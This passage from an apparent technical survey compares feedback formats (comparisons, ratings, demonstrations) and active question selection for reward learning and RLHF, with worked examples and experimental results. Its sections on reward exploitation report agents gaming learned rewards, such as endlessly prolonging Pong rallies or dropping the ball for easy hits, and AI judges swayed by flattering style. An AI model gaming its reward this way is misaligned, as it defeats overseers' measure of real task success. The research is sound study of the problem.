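
| | True reward | With 2 points added per step |
|---|---|---|
| Two smooth steps | −2 | +2 |
| Two steps, with a small spill that costs 1 point | −3 | +1 |
| Complete delivery in 3 steps | −3 | +3 |
| Complete delivery in 10 steps | −10 | +10 |

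The two short clips differ by 1 point in both columns, so with β = 1 the person prefers the smooth one 73% of the time under either reward function. Any two clips of equal length have the same preference probability under both functions, because the constant adds the same amount to each clip. Yet the arm should deliver the coffee as quickly as possible under the true reward and never deliver it under the other.

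Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. Many systems avoid it by making every run equally long. Comparing the two complete deliveries would also settle it, since people who want their coffee prefer the quick one. Comparisons of fragments of any length do so well in the table because they include comparing a single step with no step at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use a related remedy in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They let clips continue after the end of a run, with the reward fixed at zero, so that people can compare finishing with carrying on.

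A rating with a fixed zero also determines what each step is worth. If 0 means "as good as having already finished" and the person rates two smooth steps −2, each step is worth −1 and the arm should finish. If each step were worth +1, the person would rate them +2.

This fails if the user's rating scale drifts. Suppose the user gets used to the slow arm and by the end of the session adds 4 points to every rating. Two smooth steps then get +2, as the wrong reward function predicts. If the shift were constant, the system could remove it by subtracting the rating of a two-step clip from the rating of a five-step clip, leaving the reward for three steps. But if the user rates the short clip −2 before the shift and the long one −5 + 4 = −1 after it, the subtraction gives +1 for three steps instead of −3. Collecting more ratings does not help if they all drift in the same way.

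White and colleagues' method gives up the fixed zero altogether, because it fits the boundaries between classes to each person's ratings.

### Reward size or reliability

Only the product of β and the reward affects a user's answers, so a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and β = 1 gives every answer with the same probability as one with weights of 1.6 and 1.2 and β = 0.5. The second user cares twice as much but is half as reliable, and no number of comparisons or demonstrations can distinguish the two users.

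This hardly matters for a robot with one owner, because both sets of weights lead to the same best route, but it does matter when the system has to weigh the reward against something else, such as the effort of answering a question or another person's wishes. If one member of a household picks B over A 73% of the time and another picks A over B 62% of the time, the first may care more or may answer more carefully. One way to find out is to measure β with a known reward function, as Ghosal and colleagues did.

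Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a similar result for a model in which each answer from a language model has its own average reward and spread of opinions. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward or the common scale of rewards and spreads, but two coarse absolute judgements are enough to fix both. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution, and 84% of judgements put an answer above a threshold of 4 ("acceptable") and 16% above 6 ("good"). The average is then 5 and the standard deviation is 1. In the experiments, these judgements came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. If people made the judgements, their thresholds would have to stay fixed.

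### Comparing any trajectory with any other

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the reward function chooses examples for a learner. It proves that unlimited comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions further than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or presses of a stop button do.

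The three coffee routes show why. If we ignore the size of the weights, only their direction matters, and it can initially be anywhere in 360 degrees. A demonstration of C implies that C is at least as good as A and B, so w₁ ≥ 0 and 3w₂ ≥ w₁, which leaves 72 degrees. Comparing A with B adds the constraint w₁ ≥ w₂ and leaves 27. More demonstrations would not add this constraint, because a user who never makes mistakes always takes C. A correction could add it, since all three routes begin at the same place and the user could correct A to B. Comparisons have an advantage over corrections only if the arm has several starting points and the user can compare runs that begin at different ones.

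The propositions rest on the strong assumptions that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the teacher never makes mistakes, and that the teacher can compare any two trajectories possible in the environment. They therefore don't cover rewards that need a neural network, ordinary human error, or robots that can only show what they have already managed to do. Ignoring mistakes especially disadvantages demonstrations, because they reveal more when the demonstrator is imperfect.

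The proof first notes that everything a demonstration implies is also the answer to some comparison, so comparisons reveal at least as much as demonstrations. To show that they reveal more, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison does not follow from the demonstrations, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They leave out ratings, but under the same ideal conditions an exact rating of every trajectory would determine every comparison.

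The ranking of the formats changes when there are few questions. When Larian and colleagues allowed five questions per format in a small grid world, demonstrations left the fewest candidate reward functions, because each demonstration implies many inequalities.

They also prove that a single environment can leave the reward undetermined for ever. Suppose the detour is closed and the two distances always add up to 80 centimetres, as they do for A and B. Moving the cup away from the laptop then always brings it closer to the person by the same amount, so comparisons and demonstrations can reveal at most w₁ − w₂. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 fit the answers no better than −0.1 and −0.3, although a user with the negative weights wants the cup close to both the laptop and the person. A different table layout would distinguish the two pairs, and so would exact ratings with a fixed zero, because only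 one pair of weights gives A a rating of 5.2 and B a rating of 5.8.

A learned reward can also contain an error that matters only in a new environment. Demonstrations show only that the coffee arm's shortcut is worth 0.5 on average. A reward function that gives 0.5 to both success and a spill fits the demonstrations as well as one that gives 11 to success and −10 to a spill. If the chance of a spill rises to 60%, the true average falls to −1.6, but the learned reward still favours the shortcut. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the chances of outcomes differ between two environments, rewards learned in this way can be wrong by any amount in the new one.

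### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that for many problems, an ordinary reinforcement learning program can learn from comparisons without much modification. A translator between the program and the person supplies the rewards:

1. It keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far, and one fixed reference trajectory.
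2. When the program needs the reward for a new trajectory, the translator checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference. If they do, it returns that number without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it has people compare the trajectory with the reference many times, converts the frequency into a reward gap, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

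With A as the reference and β = 1, the coffee user would pick B 65% of the time and C 83% of the time. The translator would give rewards of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.6 for C. Each is 5.2 lower than the true reward, and this constant shift does not affect the best policy.

Wang and colleagues prove that the program needs no more runs in the environment than it would with real rewards, and that the number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward function is, not on how many runs the program makes. But the guarantee can require a great many comparisons, because the upper limit on their number grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into answer probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, this factor is about 26 if the rewards of two trajectories never differ by more than 1 point, and about 22,600 if they differ by up to 5.

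The result also assumes that every run has the same length, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the curve is known. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, the best policy may remain undetermined even when there are only two possible curves. The same can happen if people never make mistakes. The method also needs fifty independent answers about the same pair, but someone who sees a pair fifty times will probably remember their first answer.

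### Judging decisions instead of totals

All these results assume a correct model of how people answer. The usual model for comparisons assumes that people compare the clips' total rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022) argue that people also consider where each clip begins and ends. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and one clip shows two steps towards the goal while another shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

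Their alternative is regret, the amount that a clip's decisions cost compared with the best possible behaviour. Without chance events, it is

regret = V\*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the most reward the agent can still earn from a state. The regret is 0 for the clip that approaches the goal and 4 for the other, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

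Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who had learned the rules of a delivery game with rewards in dollars. The regret model gave people's answers an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but with small amounts of data the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often. With large amounts, both succeeded. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

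If people do judge by regret and the system accounts for this, unlimited comparisons always determine the best policy, even if people never make mistakes. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is no longer a problem, because it changes which decisions are good and therefore how people answer.

If the system wrongly assumes that people judge totals, it learns a score for each decision, ideally zero for the best action and negative for the rest. The 2023 paper shows that an agent using exact scores as its reward would still find the best policy in the same environment, which may explain why the usual model works so well. But the scores reflect which moves were good in the old surroundings, so they may mislead the arm once someone moves the laptop. Estimated scores are also never exact. If the agent can repeat a loop of actions whose scores add up to slightly more than zero, it will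 never finish. If the scores in every loop add up to less than zero, it will finish even when it should continue.

Demonstrations largely avoid this confusion, because the step-by-step model assumes that people choose actions for their consequences. Ratings are as vulnerable to it as comparisons. If the coffee user gives 0 to any clip without bad decisions, a rating of 0 no longer shows what a step is worth. Clearer instructions might help with both ratings and comparisons, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores how to get people to answer the way the system assumes.

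### Cycles and disagreements

Both models assume that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a person can violate this assumption when different qualities decide different comparisons. A group can violate it even if every member is consistent. For example, if three annotators rank three chatbot answers as X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

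No reward function can represent this cycle. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives every answer the same reward. If they compare only X with Y and Y with Z, it ranks X first and predicts that 80% prefer X to Z, when only 33% do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the learned reward depends on which pairs are in the data. This is a particular danger in active preference learning, because the system chooses the pairs and its choices may determine which answer it ranks first. Cycles may also be common in large groups. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows.

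One solution is to give up on a single best answer. Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. They find it by having two copies of the agent compete. In the example, this policy picks X, Y and Z with equal probability, which leaves the disagreement visible but unresolved. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that if one answer beats all the others, this approach always picks it.

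Average ratings never form a cycle. If the first annotator gives X, Y and Z scores of 10, 5 and 0, while the other two use only 4, 5 and 6, X wins with an average of 6.3. This is reasonable if the first annotator cares more, but not if they only use more of the scale. Demonstrations would not reveal the cycle, since each annotator would write only their favourite answer, which doesn't show how they rank the others.

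Comparisons can also fail to show how preferences vary within a group. Suppose half of one group of annotators ranks three answers X–Y–Z and the other half ranks them Z–Y–X, while in a second group all six possible rankings are equally common. Both groups split 50–50 on every pair, so if each annotator makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish the groups. Asking each annotator to pick the best of the three would distinguish them, because nobody in the first group would choose Y, while a third of the second group would.

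## Which answers train the better agent

A learned reward function can contain errors that never affect the agent trained on it, or one small error that ruins the agent's behavior. Researchers therefore also judge the formats by training an agent on each learned reward function and measuring how well it behaves. Most of these experiments use tasks with a known reward function, which the experimenters hide from the agent. They use it to score the agent and often also to generate the answers in place of people.

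### Comparing clips of one or two seconds

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought comparisons to tasks that need large neural networks. Their system ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acted and trained on the rewards that the reward model predicted.
2. The system took pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's latest runs. A person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
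3. The reward model trained on all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry model and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

The reward model was an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, and the system averaged their predictions. To choose questions, it drew many pairs of clips, had every network predict the answer for each pair, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

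People made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari video games. Most of these people were contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the task. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, so each task took 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. In the games, agents trained on simulated answers matched or came close to that standard in BeamRider and Pong, but never reached it in Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. But in Enduro, a racing game, training on human answers produced a better agent than training on the true reward. An untrained agent hardly ever overtakes another car, so it seldom scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

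Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, though the researchers gave the answers themselves.

### Exact scores and random questions

Christiano and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. They used simulated answers, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

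In one test, the reward model learned from scores instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better for the robots. In the Atari games, the two formats performed differently, but neither was consistently better.

The scores were exact, since the program reported each clip's true total reward. They contained all the information in the comparisons and more, so comparisons can't have worked better because they were more informative. Christiano and colleagues suspect that scores were harder to learn from because the size of the rewards varied so much. Suppose, for illustration, that most clips are worth between 0 and 2 points and a few are worth 1,000. Predicting 900 for one of the 1,000-point clips adds 10,000 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for a clip worth 0 and a clip worth 2 adds only 8. Training therefore mostly reduces the errors on the few high-reward clips.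 In the games, the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which avoids the problem.

The robot result is thus evidence about how to train on scores, but it is little evidence about whether to ask people for them. The researchers used comparisons mainly because they had found that people compare more consistently than they score.

Another test replaced the chosen pairs with random ones in both the robot and game tasks. Choosing pairs by disagreement did not reliably produce a better agent than choosing them at random, and in some tasks it produced a worse one. The next section describes later studies that tested this more thoroughly.

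A third test, for the robots only, used comparisons of single frames instead of clips. Matching the original results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. With longer clips, the system learned more per clip but less per frame.

### Twenty minutes of play

Comparisons are of little use when every clip shows an agent getting nowhere. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore had the agent imitate an expert player first. The expert had recorded between three and nine rounds of each game. The agent then continued with up to 6,800 comparisons of randomly chosen clips, most of them answered by a program. Whether the demonstrations helped depended on the game:

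| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Large gain; no progress at all without them |
| Hero, Q\*bert | Large gain |
| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | No significant effect |
| Seaquest | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | Harmful |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, and the answer is usually "equal". The demonstrations took the agent to places where there was something to compare. At the speeds Ibarz and colleagues assume, the expert's five rounds of Montezuma's Revenge lasted about 20 minutes and achieved something that 6,800 comparisons, which take about nine hours, could not. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance.

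Training on comparisons worked better than pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. The advantage was clearest where the demonstrator was weak. In Enduro, for example, the expert averaged only 641 points, and every trained agent did better than a human player.

Ibarz and colleagues also turned the demonstrations into comparisons by pairing the expert's clips with the agent's early ones and marking the expert's as better. This helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had never used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall.

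Most agents did about as well with contractors' answers as with simulated ones, but those playing Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong did clearly worse. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent learned that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

### How an agent exploits a learned reward

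Training searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so it tends to find behaviour that the reward model overvalues. This is reward hacking with a learned reward function instead of a written one. Suppose the coffee arm can choose between 100 routes that are all worth 5, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 7.5. With 10,000 routes, it will be about 8.9, although the chosen route is still worth 5.

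Ibarz and colleagues tested for reward hacking by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. A finished reward model should have made learning easier, but no new agent did significantly better than the original. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising while their true score collapsed.

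Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they asked all their questions at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, so the agent kept the ball in play endlessly.

The remedy is to keep asking people about the agent's current behaviour. Once the agent finds a behaviour that the reward model overvalues, that behaviour appears in its runs and people can judge it. Suppose the model predicts 7.5 for one route and 5 for another, when both are worth 5. With β = 1, the predicted chance that the user prefers the first route is 92%. The user actually picks it half the time, so a few comparisons will reveal the error. A single rating of about 5 could also reveal it, if the user's scale is stable. A demonstration helps if the system requests it in the situations the agent now gets into, and learns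 from it that the user's route is better than the agent's. ReQueST, described earlier, looks for overvalued behaviour before any agent has trained on the reward model.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When it was updated with fresh answers, scores sometimes dropped for a while and then recovered. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations of the same remedy. Exploitation decreased with new rounds of labels, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some exploitation always remained. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable variant, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

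New answers don't help if the error comes from people's answers. The contractors who rewarded hitting the ball in Pong would presumably have kept doing so.

### Six kinds of simulated answer

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six formats in ten simulated environments: six robots that walk, run or swim, one robot arm and three driving tasks. A program generated all the answers:

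| Format | How the program produced an answer |
|---|---|
| Rating | It divided the range of total rewards into ten equal intervals and gave each clip a number from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | It preferred the clip with the higher total and left out near-ties |
| Demonstration | It used the best run by a group of well-trained agents |
| Correction | It paired that run with a worse clip from the same starting point |
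| Description | It gave a score to a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | It said which of two such groups was better |

Each format had 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, except the two descriptive formats, which had 10,000 groups. The researchers repeated the main experiments with five datasets and random seeds. They trained the reward model once and then kept it fixed, so no new answers corrected it.

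With perfect answers, ratings, comparisons and demonstrations all trained competent agents, but none was best in every environment. In three environments, some formats produced agents that performed as well as the expert agents. The two descriptive formats generally worked best, but people may find descriptive answers hard to give. Demonstrations worked best in Swimmer. In Ant, a four-legged robot, every format produced much worse agents than training on the true reward did.

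The Ant result is surprising because Ant's learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. In Humanoid the correlation was lower, yet agents came close to expert performance, particularly with demonstrations. A reward model can be accurate on the clips in its dataset and still give the wrong rewards for behavior that a new agent discovers. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues warn of this limit, though they did not test whether it explains the Ant result. Either way, a reward model's accuracy on stored clips is a poor predictor of how well the agent it trains will perform.

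As more random error was added, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on demonstrations, which had started lower. The agents often got worse by less than the reward models. Moderate error sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips. Swimmer was among the environments most sensitive to error.

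These tests do not show which format copes best with human error. For demonstrations, the program altered the recorded states and actions after the run, but a mistake a person makes early in a demonstration affects everything that follows.

The researchers also combined the formats by averaging the predictions of the six reward models, sometimes giving more weight to the more certain predictions. In HalfCheetah, a running robot, the combination matched the best single format. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average single format. In earlier trials on HalfCheetah, averaging two formats gave better results than either alone, unless one of them was corrections, the weakest format there.

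Simulated answers also take no human time, so the study could use the same number of answers for every format. A person would need about 13 hours to make 10,000 comparisons at the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, and hardly anyone could give even one good demonstration by steering every joint of a simulated humanoid. Because all the answers came from the same reward function, no format was affected by raters whose standards drift or who notice different things when comparing than when rating.

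Human answers can make the trained agent better or worse, as they did in Enduro and Pong. Yet Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work on preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024 that found researchers had tested fewer than half of their algorithms on people other than themselves.

### The same number of answers for every format

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns a single reward function from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops, in which a person interrupts the agent when it has done too badly. It uses a separate model of how people answer in each format, so it doesn't have to average reward models that use different scales.

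In one experiment, every format or combination had the same total number of answers, 64 in most tasks and 256 in a lunar landing task. A program supplied them. On the scale used here, 0 is a random agent and 100 an agent trained on the true reward:

| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Demonstrations | Ratings and demonstrations | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 62 | 45 | 99 | 62 |
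| Grid with sparse rewards | 70 | 65 | 61 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 75 | 59 | 45 | 56 | 46 |
| Lunar landing | 48 | 57 | 116 | 101 | 112 |

In two other control tasks, every format and combination scored above 97. The averages for the cliff and sparse grids have standard errors of up to about 12 points, so the differences between the single formats there may be due to chance. The advantage of demonstrations in lunar landing is far too large to be due to chance. But each demonstration counts as one answer here, although it may take a person much longer to give than a comparison.

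Using all four formats worked poorly in the grids, probably because 64 answers left too few of each kind. In another experiment, each format had its own supply of answers: in the grids, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops. All four together then scored 95 to 100, so much of the benefit of combining formats in the grids came from having more answers.

Combining feedback formats protected against wrong assumptions about how reliable people's answers are. Baur and colleagues made one format much less reliable than the system assumed. When that format was comparisons, ratings or stops, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance in the cliff and sparse grids, but it kept only 38 to 50% when the format was demonstrations. This is a good reason to check how skilled the demonstrator is when a system relies on a single demonstration.

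R4, the rating method of Kharyal and colleagues, was tested against three comparison methods on six simulated robot tasks, again with equal numbers of answers. It learned significantly faster than all the other methods in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four. Each comparison involves watching two clips, so people would have had to watch twice as much to compare as to rate. However, the simulated ratings contained no errors. R4 also beat White and colleagues' rating method, so the result reflects the algorithm as well as the format.

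Tests on real robots are rarer. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), people steered a robot arm through 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks, such as opening a drawer, and Google's Gemini model rated the recordings. The reward learned from these ratings helped to train the arm. The robot experiment compared this method only with copying the demonstrations and with rewarding success alone, so it doesn't show whether asking for comparisons instead of ratings would have worked better.

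### Language models trained on ratings, comparisons or both

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), language model developers usually train on comparisons and often keep ratings only as additional information. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had little success with such converted ratings, so they collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of answers. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

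The researchers trained reward models on about 6,800 of these pairs. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer:

| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

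The weighted version multiplies the usual penalty for a wrong prediction by the strength of the preference:

penalty = −m · log P(better answer preferred)

Here P comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" answer counts as much as three "slightly better" answers.

Ratings alone beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but weighting the comparisons by strength of preference removed most of the difference. Much of the benefit of ratings may therefore come from information about strength, which people can also give while comparing. However, annotators compared the answers after rating them, so the two formats were not independent. The researchers also used the best combined reward model to train a language model. It scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, which was the highest score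 at the time, but this result does not show how much each format contributed.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the use of preference strength in training language models. They compared ordinary training on comparisons with a version that uses the amounts annotators said they would pay for the better answer, and penalises the squared difference between that amount and the gap in reward. Models trained with the amounts scored higher on benchmarks such as Arena Hard, which Whitfill and Slocum attribute to giving priority to large improvements. In an ordinary training run, they found that 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell. Training thus trades off some answers against others, and plain comparisons don't show which trade-offs are worthwhile.

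Comparisons have a further weakness when a language model makes them instead of a person. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI judges that were told to consider only how well an answer followed instructions. An assertive, wordy or flattering style often changed their verdict when they compared two answers, and did so less often when they scored each answer separately. The study did not train agents on these verdicts, but an agent trained on such comparisons would have an incentive to adopt that style.

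The evidence on written demonstrations is harder to interpret. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* concludes that pairs made from successive rewrites of an answer are more effective training data than ordinary comparisons. But only the models trained on rewrites had first learned to imitate the fully improved answers, so the lower performance of the model trained on ordinary comparisons may be due to the missing demonstrations as much as to the comparisons.

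## Whether choosing the questions pays

Picking questions at random takes almost no computing time and does not require the system to estimate its own uncertainty. Choosing them therefore has to save enough answers to justify the extra work. Christiano and colleagues' test suggests that it may not, because the chosen pairs were not reliably better than random ones. Selection has often saved many questions with small reward models, but the results for large language models conflict.

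### Robots and small reward models

When a program has only a few weights to estimate, it can calculate fairly accurately what it would learn from each answer. In the mini-golf experiment, the robot learned more from chosen questions than from random ones. The main drawback is the delay after every answer while the program updates its belief and searches for a new pair. In four simulated tasks, including driving and swimming, this took 36 to 146 seconds per question.

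*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) cut this to about 3 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time from a prepared set of 500,000. Taking the ten most informative questions works badly, because they may all be nearly identical. The paper's best method represents each question as an arrow, which is longer for more informative questions and points in a similar direction for similar ones. The program adds questions one by one so that the arrows span the largest possible volume. Suppose the first arrow has length 1. A second arrow of length 0.9, only 10 degrees away, spans an area of 0.16 with it. An arrow of length 0.5 at a right angle to the first spans 0.5, so the program picks that question even though it is less informative.

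In simulations with 100 different reward functions per task, this batch method learned more in the first four minutes than methods that asked random questions, many of which were redundant, or chose questions one at a time. The simulated users never made mistakes. The setup also favoured the batch method over the one-at-a-time method, which had to construct its trajectories from scratch instead of picking from the prepared set. Ten people then taught two of the tasks, but none answered random questions, so only the simulations show an advantage over random choice.

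Even an informative question can be wasted if the answer does not affect what the robot does. Comparing routes A and B helps to show whether the coffee user is laptop-minded or person-minded, but both users want the detour C. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore choose the question with the highest

expected value of f(R, R′) after the answer

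where R and R′ are two reward functions drawn from the updated belief, and f measures how similar the behaviour is that they lead to. If f only checks whether both favour the same route, comparing A with B has no value while the detour is open. If the arm will later work at a table without a detour, the designer can compute f for that table, and the question becomes useful. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the probability of the weights themselves.

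Ellis and colleagues tested this on rewards learned in one setting and used in another. In one test, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm then used the learned reward. In another, the system learned a reward for writing quality from comments in a pet health forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The method was up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transferred. However, the experiments did not compare the method with asking random questions, and a program supplied the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward.

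### Comparisons without a separate reward model

Most tests of selection in language models use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It treats the language model itself as the reward model. The implicit reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β · log[ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

where p is the probability that the model now gives the answer and p₀ is the probability before this training. Here β is not a person's rationality but a constant that controls how far the model may move from where it started. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model so that people's actual choices become more probable. Suppose β is 0.2, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The difference in reward is 0.2 · (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.28, so the model predicts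 that people prefer the first answer 57% of the time.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early positive result. In each round, the model writes two answers to each of several thousand prompts. The program sends the judge the 128 pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, then retrains the model from its starting point on all the labels so far. The idea is that a large difference means the model is confident about the pair, so it has a lot to learn if it turns out to be wrong. A variant first narrows the prompts to those with the highest entropy, where the model is least certain what to write.

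The experiments used two models of about 0.8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human judges. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text, averaged over nine runs. Film reviews were compared with the original model's, and summaries with ones written by a person.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Largest reward difference | Entropy, then reward difference |
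|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing pairs by reward difference raised the win rate by 1 to 6 points once the model had learned from its first batch. The chosen pairs included many on which the model was confidently wrong.

### Half the labels, with help from the model

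Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, proved a limit on how many comparisons a system needs. Their algorithm asks only when its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

d² / Δ²

where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest difference in reward between the best answer to a prompt and any worse one. The limit does not grow with the number of prompts the system handles. But halving Δ quadruples it, and the algorithm needs to know Δ in advance. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

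For language models, Ji and colleagues combine the idea with DPO. Their system asks a person to compare two responses when the difference in implicit reward is small, and otherwise uses the model's own prediction as the label. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its explanation and query counts fit the rule described here.) This is nearly the opposite of Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which sends the judge the pairs with the largest differences.

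They trained a model of 7 billion parameters on a dataset of 62,000 comparisons and measured its average score on six standard tests:

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on comparisons | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Selected pairs, others labelled by the model | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Selected pairs only | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

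The selective method beat ordinary DPO with about half the labels, but ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when training stopped after a little over half of its labels. Without the model's own labels, the selective method did slightly worse than ordinary DPO stopped early. The gain therefore seems to come from those labels, and it is concentrated in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five tests, ordinary DPO averaged 62.0 and the selective method 61.7. Ji and colleagues note that their proof does not cover the practical method.

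### Random choice in newer models

In the most extensive of these tests, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions, with 10,000 examples for each goal. The models wrote new answers throughout training. With the same number of labels, one version picked pairs of these answers at random, and the other used entropy and then reward difference, following Muldrew and colleagues.

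AI judges took the place of people. They were DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version, and how much the model's accuracy changed on standard tests of general ability. Across 27 combinations of goal, model and judge, each with three runs, the higher average win rate went to:

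| Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |

Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but selection clearly had no consistent advantage. Some of the larger differences favoured random choice. When Qwen3-1.7B learned harmlessness from the middle-sized GPT-5 judge, for example, its win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. Selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds for one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

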